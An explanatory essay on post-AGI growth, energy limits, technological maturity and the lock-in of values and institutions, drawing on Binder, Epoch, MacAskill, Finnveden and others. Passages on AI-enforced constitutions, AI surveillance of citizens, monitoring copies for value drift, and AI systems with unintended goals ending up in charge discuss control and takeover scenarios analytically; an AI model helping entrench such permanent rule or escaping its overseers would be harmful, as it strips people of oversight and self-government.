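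Binder accepts that some tasks may resist automation. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, workers released from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. At the pace he describes, that would take about eight years, and by then engineers would probably have automated the remaining task. This is a good answer if almost anyone can do that task, but a poor one if it is repairing the machines that make advanced chips, which only a few thousand people may know how to do. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. That seems right, and Binder treats full automation as an assumption.

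### Energy as a speed limit

A power system's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce as much energy as it took to build. A solar panel that took 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day has a payback time of ten days. If all the panels' output went into making more panels, their number would grow by a tenth each day, and an economy that ran on them could not grow faster for long. The shortest possible doubling time is about 0.7 times the payback time.

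For an American electricity supply built from present-day solar farms, Binder puts the payback time at about 1.6 years, which alone rules out doubling in much less than 1.1 years. But most of the material in a solar panel is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors. To grow faster, an economy could instead use thin plastic film that lasted a year, with layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal that manufacturers do not yet use on a large scale. Binder calculates that such a system, with batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, would have a payback time of about ten days. After he adds the energy in the factories and the time it takes to build them, the shortest doubling time is about 16 days.

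Unlike the estimate from flies and rats, this one is based on a list of parts, but it covers only energy. Robots and chips have much longer supply chains, and Binder thinks they could be slower to multiply. The panels would also use up known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 trillion watts, about five times present energy use. Engineers would then have to extract iodine from seawater and find a design without caesium.

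The distance to the physical limits, measured in doublings of energy use, can now be turned into years.

| Energy use | Doublings from today | One every 20 months | One every year | One every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 times today's, roughly the most that solar power on Earth could supply | 11.5 | 19 years | 12 years | 1 year |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 13 | 22 years | 13 years | 1.1 years |
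| The Sun's whole output | 44 | 73 years | 44 years | 3.7 years |

Binder estimates that an economy that reinvests half its output would double every twenty months. The slow start he assumes would add about four years to the figures in the column for yearly doubling. On these estimates, a fully automated economy could use most of the energy available on Earth within about two decades, even if people consumed half of what it made.

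The bottom row is much more speculative, because there are no input-output tables for factories in space. Travel between planets takes months, so the number of machines could not double every month unless everything they needed was close by. Engineers could acquire the know-how much earlier than the build-out, perhaps after a few doublings, once they had enough laboratories and test sites.

### How hard is a particular machine?

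Doubling times describe how fast an economy could make more of what it already knows how to make, but they don't show when it could make anything new. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to invent radically faster than people could, and to have "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" after a year or two.

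Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) starts from her claim and splits it in two. The first half is that AI would improve very quickly once it did all AI research. Epoch finds this quite plausible, because the bottlenecks it has studied do not clearly seem strong enough to prevent it. The second is that enough of these AI workers could build such things within a couple of years. Some technologies are much harder to develop than others, and Epoch complains that hardly anybody has worked out how hard a probe, a nanofactory or a new bioweapon would be.

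Epoch proposes that some researchers do so in three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely. One example is a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. State assumptions about AI. Each AI system might be able to do any remote job while running on a single H100, a common AI chip, and the researcher would also specify how many systems there were, how fast they worked and what machines they controlled.
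3. Estimate how long those systems would need to develop the technology, or what resources it would take.

The researcher would then vary the assumptions to find out which ones change the answer. Epoch uses the term "exploratory engineering" for working out a detailed, feasible route to a future technology, and the method overlaps with the theoretical applied science that Bostrom relies on. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket reached space, the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel and that gunpowder could not. The writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed using three satellites at fixed points above the equator to relay signals around the world, about 19 years before this was done. Epoch admits that it picked successes and that including the failures might make the method look worse.

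Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg have already applied the method to the far future. They combined a probe design from the 1980s with a procedure for taking planets apart, and argued that within decades humanity could launch a project to settle the whole reachable universe. Epoch thinks the second step is missing, and the only public work it could name that made explicit assumptions about AI labour was Binder's on energy. Epoch regards the fruit-fly comparison as weak evidence on its own. It also doubts that growth in gross domestic product (GDP) can stand in for this kind of study, because a world economy 100 times larger might or might not have reached the stars.

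Epoch starts by considering a billion AI systems that only match the best human experts, to answer the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence could do. If these systems could build nanotechnology in a few years, smarter ones could too. If they could not, the two sides of the debate would at least know which further abilities they were arguing about.

A one-tonne version of Cotra's spacecraft would have about 5.5 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy at 99 per cent of the speed of light. That is about ten months of present world energy use, even with no waste, and Binder estimates that energy production would not double even once in the first two years. A one-gram craft would need only about half a minute of present world energy use. Either craft would take more than four years to reach the nearest other star, and its first report would take another four to come back. Within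 two years, AI systems might have a convincing design and perhaps a tiny prototype, but not a proven way of travelling between stars. For molecular nanotechnology, the difficulty is more in the chemistry than the energy, and there is no similarly short calculation.

### Would society be slower than the machines?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the pace depends mostly on people and institutions. They see AI as "normal technology", meaning a powerful general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. Their essay *AGI is not a milestone*, from their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that AI's economic effects will take decades, because companies have to develop useful products, train staff and reorganize, and governments have to change laws. In a later guide to their views, they stress that they expect this even if AI's abilities keep advancing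 rapidly.

Good historical examples support the view that physical change can be slow. Factory owners who first bought electric motors often just put one where the steam engine had been, and the large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged whole buildings around many small motors. Self-driving cars also took decades, because they had to learn on real roads, where mistakes are dangerous. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone involved knows the delay is harmful. In slides for a talk, Narayanan contrasts the 40 per cent of American adults who were using generative AI with the 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours in which they used it.

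That last figure dates from the early years of chatbots, and adoption has been much faster in some places since. Anthropic's staff handed most of their programming to AI in little more than a year. Software companies have few regulators and their staff like new tools, so this is close to the fastest case. But an AI system that could learn a job, unlike a motor, would require much less rearranging of the workplace. Binder expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or trains. Narayanan and Kapoor are extremely sceptical that AI agents will ever fit into a workplace so easily.

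In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation, Cotra and Narayanan discuss whether AI can learn messy real-world work from games, code and simulations, where practice is easy. Narayanan thinks it will often have to learn inside real organizations, which slows it down, but he accepts that strong results from simulated training would count against his view.

Much of this disagreement concerns how long AI would take to reach every hospital, court and farm. Cotra replies that she is asking where the first explosive consequences will appear. The most cautious adopters determine when the last job disappears, but they cannot delay a government or company that moves first, and people with harmful aims will not wait for a regulator's approval. An automated arms industry would need mines, power stations and factories, but it would not need doctors or schoolteachers to agree to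 use AI. Binder points out that if production doubles every year, a two-year head start means producing four times as much.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone could get such a head start. Hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, so its secrets spread fast, and in 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind the leading American ones. They think the advantage will go to the country that makes better use of AI throughout its economy. They concede that self-improving AI could have some sudden effects before it had spread widely. Narayanan told Cotra that he would substantially change his views if AI companies were letting their systems lead teams, handle purchasing and move large sums of money.

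The value of a 6- to 12-month lead depends on how quickly production doubles. If it doubled every year, the leader would have 1.4 to 2 times as much production as a rival that started with equal industry, and a rival that started with twice as much industry would not fall behind. If it doubled every month, the leader would have 64 to 4,096 times as much as an initially equal rival. A rival can copy an AI model in months but would still have to build its own factories.

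## Why values and institutions might last once invention ends

According to the third premise, the values and distribution of power in place when technology nears its ceiling would tend to last, perhaps for as long as civilization does. The end of invention can't fully explain this, since dynasties rose and fell even when technology hardly changed.

### What lock-in means

An outcome is path-dependent if it would have been different had earlier events gone another way. Most path-dependence fades. For example, who wins an election affects next year's taxes, but probably not the taxes of the year 5000. The third premise requires effects that hardly fade.

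Finnveden and colleagues call such cases lock-in. They define a feature of the world as locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. These are the probabilities that a very well-informed observer would give after watching millions of similar civilizations. Human extinction counts as lock-in, and so does the moment when independent groups leave Earth in different directions and make it permanently impossible for humanity to act together. Finnveden and colleagues are mainly concerned with global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to adopt values outside that set.

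MacAskill thinks this is the best definition available, but he explains in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that he finds the word "lock-in" awkward because it suggests a state that nobody can leave. In many of the cases that worry him, the people in power could change course at any time but never want to.

One could instead call a society locked in whenever its present state is very likely to persist, but whether a society qualifies then depends on how precisely one describes that state. Under a loose description, such as "most people are content", a free and changeable society would count as locked in just because its people stayed content for thousands of years. A strict description would exclude a society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust, because its state keeps changing. In *What is lock-in*, the group Formation Research defines lock-in as a feature of the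 world staying stable for a long time, and accepts that the Great Wall of China then counts as an example.

Some events also shape the distant future without keeping anything the same. If the United States or China came to dominate the world, the winner's system of government might change beyond recognition over the following centuries, but what eventually happened could still depend on which country had won. MacAskill concludes that lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path-dependence, with no sharp cutoff.

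Lock-in need not be bad. Finnveden and colleagues admit that their definition of lock-in covers both a rash decision to freeze one person's opinions and a society that is unlikely to change its values because it has considered them very carefully.

### What has upset past orders

The main causes of upheaval differ in how much the end of invention would do about them.

| Cause of upheaval | Example | Effect of maturity by itself | What else it would take |
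|---|---|---|---|
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | Ends it | Nothing |
| Death and succession | Soviet and Chinese policy changed after Stalin and Mao died | None, unless people use the means it offers | Leaders who do not die, or successors designed to share their values |
| Unreliable institutions | Armies join coups or fail to stop them | None | AI systems that enforce the rules and keep their goals |
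| Environmental shocks | Droughts, floods and epidemics | Makes them easier to predict and survive | Reserves and spare sites, built in advance |
| Outside rivals | The Spanish and their local allies conquered the Aztecs | Ends surprise inventions, but not rivals | World hegemony or defence dominance |

New technology can change people's values as well as who rules them. Farming let people live in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and Finnveden and colleagues think people probably became more willing to accept hierarchy as a result. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse list the inventions of the past century beside its political changes, including decolonization, feminism and the spread of fascism and communism. The list doesn't show which inventions caused which changes.

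Removing one of several causes of a regime's fall adds little to how long it lasts. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five causes gives a regime a 0.2 per cent chance of falling in any year. The regime would last about 100 years on average, or about 125 if new technology were no longer one of the causes.

The causes of change in values and institutions overlap, so the end of invention would add more stability than an estimate that treats each cause separately would suggest. Japan had almost given up guns during its long isolation, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The fleet was an outside rival, and its power came from technology that Japan lacked. At technological maturity, no rival could arrive with an unknown weapon, though one could still arrive with more ships.

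The evidence on death fits the same pattern. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Finnveden and colleagues also mention a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if nobody aged. Both can be true, because most dictators lose power in some other way before they grow old, while those who die in office often leave successors with different ideas.

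### Rulers and citizens who never change

Technology could let a ruler stay in power without ever needing a successor. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or training an AI system to imitate him closely. Stalin could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

A regime could also design its citizens. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. He thinks a future dictator would be more likely to rule a contented population than the secretly hostile one found in most dystopian fiction. A ruler who knew that no citizen would ever rebel would have no need for surveillance.

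### How an AI-run institution could keep its purpose

In Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century lock-in*, Karnofsky called his main treatment of the subject "pretty hand-wavy" and pointed to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel, Finnveden and Shulman later worked out what an AI-run institution would need in order to keep the same goals for millions of years.

To preserve its values, an institution would need a record of its goals that does not decay. Writing preserves words but not judgment, so nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. A stored mind could answer such questions, such as an emulated human brain or an AI system that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders.

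Error correction would protect the stored mind from damage. The simplest method is to keep several copies and, for each bit, use the value that most of them hold. Suppose each copy of a given bit has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong after a year, independently of the others, and the institution repairs all the copies from the majority every year. With three copies, the majority would be wrong about once in 3,400 years. With five, it would be wrong about once in 100,000 years, and with 11, about once in two billion. One disaster could destroy every copy in the same building, so the institution would also have to spread the copies around the world.

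Perfect copying does not stop a mind from changing through what it learns. An institution that acts in the world has to learn about new circumstances. If AI systems hold their values as people seem to, as a mixture of many habits and intuitions, new experience could shift them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several defences:

- For each important decision, the institution starts fresh copies of the original mind and briefs them in different ways. If their verdicts depend on the order of the arguments, something has gone wrong.
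- Systems that do daily work go back to an earlier, well-tested state as often as possible.
- Copies that have learned less supervise copies that have learned more, and put them through simulated crises to see how they behave.

MacAskill describes how a dominant power could use such methods to enforce a constitution. It would build an AI system whose goal was to uphold the text, make every military and police robot obey it, and forbid anyone to build robots that did not. The original system would check later ones after they had learned a great deal. He compares this to asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton in person what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court.

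The weakest point is the briefing, because a fresh copy has to learn enough about a changed world to judge it. It may misapply its values if it learns too little, or change its mind if it learns a lot. Nobody has a general test for telling a betrayal of the old values from a sensible application of them to new facts. An institution that feared such drift enough could refuse to consider troublesome arguments, or stop philosophy and technology altogether. Finnveden and colleagues hope that few would. They know of no credible objection to the possibility of perfectly stable goals, but admit that they can't rule out every source of drift.

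Founders would also need AI systems that pursue the intended goals, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Finnveden and colleagues argue that solving an easier version of this problem would be enough. The systems would not have to be smarter than people, or compete with less carefully built systems, which a dominant institution could ban. If developers failed to solve even the easier version, Finnveden and colleagues expect that AI systems with unintended goals would probably end up in charge, rather than human politics continuing as before.

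Natural disasters pose little danger to such an institution. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural causes have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying human civilization for good this century. If that risk stayed the same, civilization would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving them for a million years. Machines should have a better chance, because large asteroids and volcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight, and machines could run on nuclear power until the dust cleared. They would have to leave Earth within a billion years or two because the Sun is growing hotter.

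A regime could use AI surveillance to deal with rebels. In 2022, renting eight advanced chips, which together have roughly the computing power of a human brain, cost about $10 an hour. At that price, one AI watcher for every person would have cost about $88,000 per person per year, several times the average income worldwide. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, which would reduce the cost to between about $300 and $15,000 after ten years. These figures assume that an AI system could do a human guard's work with no more computing than a brain uses. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a regime would need to watch everyone so closely, since it would mainly have to stop people from building very destructive weapons or settling in space beyond its reach.

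They consider the arguments about storage and physical defence solid, and the argument about constant goals less certain. Leaving aliens aside, they think an order lasting a trillion years is more likely than not to be feasible if one institution already has overwhelming power and wants to keep it.

### Hegemony and defence dominance

If one power or alliance controlled the world, it would have no outside rivals. If there were several powers, borders could still stay fixed under defence dominance, where holding territory or resources is much easier than taking them. Destructive weapons can also create this condition. MacAskill points out that nuclear weapons favour defence because even a much stronger attacker fears retaliation.

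Defence has never held a lasting advantage over attack. Castles protected their owners until cannon improved, and the trenches of the First World War held until armies learned to break through them. At technological maturity, nobody could invent a new weapon to change the balance, so whichever of attack or defence the best possible weapons favoured would keep its advantage.

MacAskill thinks defenders would probably have the advantage in a war between star systems, though he isn't confident. An attacker would have to send its forces across many light-years, and the defender would probably see them coming. The attacker could not aim at particular targets, because its information would be years old and the defender could keep moving. The defender could also surround its star with dust. A collision between a one-milligram grain and a spacecraft travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light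 would release about as much energy as 130 tonnes of TNT. As a last resort, the defender could threaten to destroy everything worth capturing.

None of this shows that defence would be easier on Earth. If the best possible weapons favoured attackers, the end of invention would make that advantage permanent, and the powers might go on fighting until one had conquered the rest. Even if defence were easier, only borders would be fixed. MacAskill notes that ideas could still spread across them, so he does not count defence dominance by itself as lock-in.

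### Is maturity necessary or sufficient?

Technological maturity would end upheaval from new inventions, but it would not be enough to lock in values and institutions. People would still die, officials would still disobey and rivals would still attack unless someone prevented these things.

Finnveden and colleagues think that values might stabilize without any special effort if technological maturity coincided with three other conditions. First, people would no longer age. Second, anyone could cheaply give AI systems any goal, and that goal would not change. Third, AI systems with different ultimate goals would be equally good at gaining money and power, so no set of values would steadily displace the others. They call this combination "not very unlikely".

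Technological maturity is not necessary for values and institutions to last, either. A world government could preserve its order by banning research. This possibility makes Finnveden and colleagues especially confident that an order could last millions of years on Earth. A dominant coalition with many loyal AI systems could also let research continue, because it could adopt each invention itself and a weak faction would be unlikely to gain enough from any one invention to overthrow the coalition.

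The third premise therefore holds only with help. What maturity adds is that an order can last without anyone suppressing research.

### Three mature worlds

Suppose three civilizations have all reached the ceiling and finished most of their building.

In the first, people settle public questions by argument and voting, with good AI advice for everyone and strong safeguards against coups. Only the safeguards are locked in, so later generations can change their laws, leaders and values at least as freely as voters can today.

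Their choices could still narrow gradually. If people stop dying, few newcomers will bring new views. MacAskill mentions the idea, often credited to the physicist Max Planck, that science advances one funeral at a time, and suggests that moral progress may work the same way. People might also learn to edit their own minds. A believer could make their faith immune to evidence and give themselves a wish to keep it. Even without a ruler, others might come under pressure to do the same with whatever opinions their neighbours thought decent.

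The second world has a dozen powers, and defence is easy. People in each can reform their own government, unless it has already handed enforcement to AI systems. They can trade, emigrate where their governments allow it and try to persuade their neighbours. But they can't take anything by force, so they live with the original division of resources. If the powers had claimed star systems on a first-come basis, the heirs of whoever launched first would own most of the galaxy. Two powers could also sign a treaty that binds their descendants and have AI systems on both sides enforce it, if each could inspect the other's systems. Competition might still spread some values at the expense of others, for example if hard-working or ruthless societies grew faster.

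In the third scenario, AI systems enforce a constitution, and later generations have only the choices it allows. It could ban weapons of mass destruction, guarantee elections and leave everything else open, or it could impose a religion. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution can be secure against revolution and still let people change it by voting.

American history shows how perfect enforcement might preserve an unjust institution. Amending the US Constitution takes the consent of three-quarters of the states. In 1860, 15 of the 33 states allowed slavery, far more than enough to block an amendment against it, and Americans ended slavery only through a civil war. An enforcer that prevented rebellion on both sides would have prevented that war, but slavery might have survived.

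If the founders had also designed the citizens, people might keep the vote but never want to use it for anything new. This could be a "desired dystopia" in the philosopher Toby Ord's classification, which appears in *What is lock-in*. People want such a world because they are misguided, and it falls far short of what they could have had. Ord's other two types are a world that almost nobody wants but people can't coordinate to change, and one that a small group imposes on the rest.

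All three worlds have the same technology. How much later generations can choose depends on the arrangements in place when invention ends and on whether anyone wants to make them permanent.

### Did slow-changing societies last?

Societies that invented little generally had unstable governments, which suggests that new technology is not the main cause of upheaval. Of the 69 Roman emperors from Augustus to Theodosius, roughly six in ten died violently. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* (2020) analyses these deaths with the survival methods that doctors apply to patients. If emperors had faced a constant risk, the length of reigns before a violent death would follow an exponential curve. Instead, a power law whose exponent changes partway through describes the data accurately. The danger therefore changed as a reign went on, which matters when estimating how long any regime might last.

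*A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (2026) fits one mathematical model to the territory of 14 empires, including the Mongol Empire and the Delhi Sultanate, which both fell long before the steam engine. The paper attributes the pattern of rise, peak and decline to the growing burden of governing, financing and supplying a large territory. All 14 empires fell, so the sample can't show how often empires fall. But if the explanation is right, the end of invention would not remove this cause of collapse. AI might remove it, since copies of one loyal AI administrator could work in every province.

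Evidence on individual rulers is mixed. According to *Survival and longevity of European rulers*, which covers reigns from 1354 to the twentieth century, reigns became shorter in southern and western Europe but not in the north, the centre or the east. Technological change sped up in all of these regions. A shorter time in office may also be a sign of stability where the law makes leaders step down.

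Values and forms of government often lasted much longer than the people in charge. China had emperors from 221 BC to 1912, although few dynasties ruled for more than three centuries. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten tried to replace his country's many gods with one and gave monuments names that described how long they would stand. After his death, the old religion gradually returned and many of the monuments came down. Egyptian society changed slowly, and its people had worshipped the old gods for more than a thousand years before Akhenaten and continued to do so for more than a thousand years after him.

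Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns came closest to the conditions in the argument. The regime had no rival at home, kept most foreigners out and allowed few guns. It lasted from 1603 to 1868, through 15 shoguns. Isolation and slow technical change were enough to keep it stable for that long, but an outside rival with better technology could end it quickly. The regime fell within 15 years of the American fleet's arrival.

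The history of religious persecution is also consistent with the idea that new technology makes values harder to control. In the thirteenth century, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. Two centuries later, the Catholic Church could not eliminate Protestantism, which had printing presses to spread it. But many other things had changed by then, including the power of the princes who protected Protestants, so this one comparison proves little.

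History therefore supports a modest version of the premise. Regimes fell even when technology changed slowly, but the slow change may have helped values last for one or two thousand years. No society has combined a lack of invention with immortal leaders or incorruptible officials, so history offers almost no direct evidence about whether values or institutions could last a million years.

### Lock-in escape velocity

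An order could last a million years without being secure for that long at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who can make it very likely that they will stay in power for ten years. They use those years to make another 20 very likely, then use the 20 to secure another 40 in the same way, and so on. He calls this lock-in escape velocity, after the idea that people could live indefinitely once medicine extends life faster than they age.

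Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in is easier if it starts gradually, because rulers can spread the cost, develop the technology as they go, and wait to decide exactly what they want to preserve. Even rulers with no interest in the distant future would have a motive to begin, because with AI they could face many lifetimes' worth of wars and power struggles within their own lifetimes.

Whether the process works depends on how fast the danger shrinks. Suppose a regime has a 10 per cent chance of falling in its first period, and this chance halves in each period after that. The probability that it survives forever is

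0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81

Most of the danger comes early, since the regime's chance of surviving the first four periods is already down to 82 per cent. If the chance of falling stayed at 10 per cent in each period, the regime would have about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods and a 0.5 per cent chance of surviving 50, and it would eventually fall.

MacAskill gives an example with periods of 10, 20 and 40 years, but does not say whether the danger to the regime shrinks from one period to the next. If it stays at 10 per cent per period and each period is twice as long as the last, the regime still falls eventually, but it has about a 17 per cent chance of lasting a million years and about a 2 per cent chance of lasting a trillion.

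The exact condition uses the hazard, h(t), which is the rate at which a regime that has survived until time t is then likely to fall. The probability of surviving until time T is

S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

The regime has some chance of surviving forever only if its chances of falling in each period add up to a finite total. In the halving example they add up to 0.2, but with a constant 10 per cent chance the total grows without limit.

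MacAskill gives this condition in a note and adds that the hazard must eventually fall faster than 1/t. For a steadily falling hazard, that is necessary but not quite enough. The function 1/(t log t) falls faster than 1/t, yet its total grows without limit, roughly as log(log t). The total of 1/(t (log t)²) is finite. The table uses natural logarithms and starts at year 3, when the hazard is around 0.3 a year in every row.

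| Hazard | Lasts to year 1,000 | Lasts to year 1 million | Lasts to year 1 trillion | Lasts forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t | 0.3% | 3 in a million | 3 in a trillion | 0 |
| 1/(t log t) | 16% | 8% | 4% | 0 |
| 1/(t (log t)²) | 47% | 43% | 42% | 40% |

The argument does not require a regime to last forever. A regime with the hazard in the middle row is certain to fall eventually, but it still has a 4 per cent chance of lasting a trillion years. If a civilization has a limited lifespan, only the total hazard over that lifespan matters. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years, a regime must keep its average risk of falling, from all causes together, below about one in ten million per year. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters alone pose about ten times that risk to human civilization each year.

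Nobody knows whether a real regime could bring its risk down that far. MacAskill points out that some values of the US Constitution's framers have survived in recognizable form for 250 years, and that AI-enforced institutions could preserve them for much longer. He thinks a regime could probably reach escape velocity already, even though the technology for permanent control does not yet exist.

The same arithmetic applies to a free society. If it had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of falling under an order that nobody could undo, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of still being free after 1,000 years, and less than a 0.01 per cent chance after 10,000. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill suggests that short periods of reflection could lead to longer ones. People who had secured ten years to think about their future could spend part of that time securing another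 20. To keep the debate open for millions of years, they would need at least one permanent safeguard, against anyone who tried to close it.

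## Whether different arrivals would lead to different futures

Even if an order could last a million years, the coming decades are decisive only if people could end up with different orders. Forethought lists the common objection to working on the quality of the long-run future that the effects of present actions eventually wash out. This would happen if every route to technological maturity led to the same order. Reflection might lead everyone to the same values, or competition might reward the same behaviour whatever people wanted. The best possible weapons might also determine who holds power, since every mature civilization could build them.

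### An American or a Chinese hegemon

Suppose that in two possible histories, one government is the first to build a superintelligence that reliably pursues the goals it is given, and uses it to dominate the world. The government is American in one history and Chinese in the other. Both worlds reach technological maturity with much the same capabilities. If the fourth premise is right, they should still differ in important ways a thousand years later.

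*The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in the series *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage in the Gulf War of 1991. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. The comparison assumes that the winner goes on to rule, but Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another 12 years, so a crushing victory does not by itself create a hegemon. *Trajectories to 2036*, a set of scenarios on the forum LessWrong, treats such dominance as probably brief, because the country in second place may still be trying to catch up.

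The EA Forum essay *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* argues that a future run by the Chinese Communist Party might give most beings reasonable welfare but would miss the far greater value that continued moral progress and liberal openness could bring. It attributes this shortfall more to the Party's system of government than to "Chinese values".

That comparison assumes that an American hegemon would stay liberal. Presidents obey courts and accept election results partly because soldiers, officials and taxpayers might otherwise stop cooperating. A government whose army and workforce were AI systems would need much less cooperation, so the two hegemons may differ less than the two systems do today.

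### Would reflection bring everyone to the same values?

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the hope that most people with power would eventually work out what makes a future good and want to bring it about. If so, it would hardly matter which hegemon won, because even a dictator would do the same. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the paper believed this.

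This kind of convergence takes more than agreement about facts. People would have to want whatever is best, even if it turned out to be something they don't care about now. Someone who wants only to help the poor would keep that goal even after learning that another was better.

People with very different outlooks agree that health and wealth are good. MacAskill and Moorhouse think advanced technology would end much of this agreement. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, but people who had plenty of both would turn to those purposes, which differ. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only getting what one wants can both support curing malaria. With enough technology, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires, which the second might consider nearly worthless.

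Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation after years of pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. The worldwide spread of liberal values may also be a historical accident. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that modern values might be less individualistic if the industrial revolution had happened in China. If so, a Chinese hegemon could change what the whole world comes to regard as moral progress.

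Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and find arguments that no human has thought of. But politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, and a ruler could give AI advisers the same job. People may also reject conclusions that would take them an enormous amount of thought to reach. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare presenting such conclusions to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

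Wealth would not necessarily make people care more about the general good. Billionaires now give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 per cent of what their wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return. The very rich might spend most of their money on others once they have all the comfort they can use, but some selfish wants have no natural limit, such as wanting more shrines to oneself than one's rival has.

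The prospects for convergence depend partly on moral realism, the view that some facts about value hold whatever anyone thinks. If such facts exist, intelligent beings might discover them as they discover facts of physics, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that convergence is then more likely. But they expect that most people would find the truth strange, even alien, and that people might learn it without caring. Even if moral beliefs always motivate those who hold them, people who suspect that acting on the truth would require sacrifices may prefer not to learn it.

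If there are no such facts, the "correct" view can only mean something like the preferences a person would have after ideal reflection, as MacAskill suggests. People start from different intuitions and would reflect in different ways, so they may not reach the same view. Even two people who both concluded that only pleasure matters could still disagree about which of a vast range of possible experiences were best.

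How much this disagreement matters depends on how high the standard for a good future is. MacAskill and Moorhouse call a future mostly great if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one, and they think few likely futures would qualify. One reason is that a future's value may depend on several factors multiplied together. In a hypothetical case, a civilization that scored 70 per cent on each of five factors would achieve only 17 per cent of the possible value. If instead many kinds of society would be nearly ideal, both hegemons could do well without agreeing on anything, and the choice between them would matter much less.

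Their pessimism also creates a difficulty for the fourth premise. If values do not converge and few futures are mostly great, the two hegemons would build different worlds, but both would probably fall far short of the best feasible future. Judged by one person's ideals, one world might achieve 1 per cent of that future's value and the other 2 per cent, so the better world would be twice as good but would still achieve only a small part of what was possible.

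Many people hope that humans would converge on the same values as one another, but not with aliens or AI systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt this, because shared human preferences seem too vague to single out a mostly great future. Anything that did lead an American and a Chinese government to the same values, such as the strength of the arguments or the nature of good experiences, would probably lead other intelligent beings to them too.

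Finnveden and colleagues concede that if all philosophically ambitious institutions came to behave alike, their claim that many different values could be made to last would apply only to institutions that refused some kinds of inquiry. A hegemon could be one of these. Even if free reflection always led to the same values, the two worlds would be alike after a thousand years only if both governments had allowed such reflection and acted on its results.

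### Trade between people who never agree

A good outcome may not require everyone to agree. Ord's *Moral Trade* describes exchanges that leave people with different moral views each believing the world is better. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie cares about recycling and Bob about litter, so Bob agrees to start recycling if Annie stops littering. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such trade is the most likely route to a mostly great future. This route would require some minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, to reach the right moral view and want to act on it.

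Groups with different values could gain enormously by dividing resources between them. If most people wanted a pleasant, familiar society and a minority wanted as many happy lives as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups could also use the same resources for different goals. If some people valued only bliss and others only wisdom, they could create beings who were both blissful and wise.

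Trade works less well between groups that always want more of the same resources and have exacting ideas about how to use them. Two religions that each want to fill the universe with worship of their own god, for example, have little to offer each other. In such cases, the share of resources that altruists start with matters a great deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess very roughly that if one person in 1,000 were altruistic, altruists would make up about 1 per cent of the people whose wants have no limit.

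A hegemon could remove even that small share. If one person in 1,000 held the right view, a ruling group of ten people chosen at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of including someone who held it. A group of 1,000 would have a 63 per cent chance, and a group of 10,000 would almost certainly include several. Rulers are not a random sample, but a hegemon with a narrow leadership would still leave fewer views represented in any trade.

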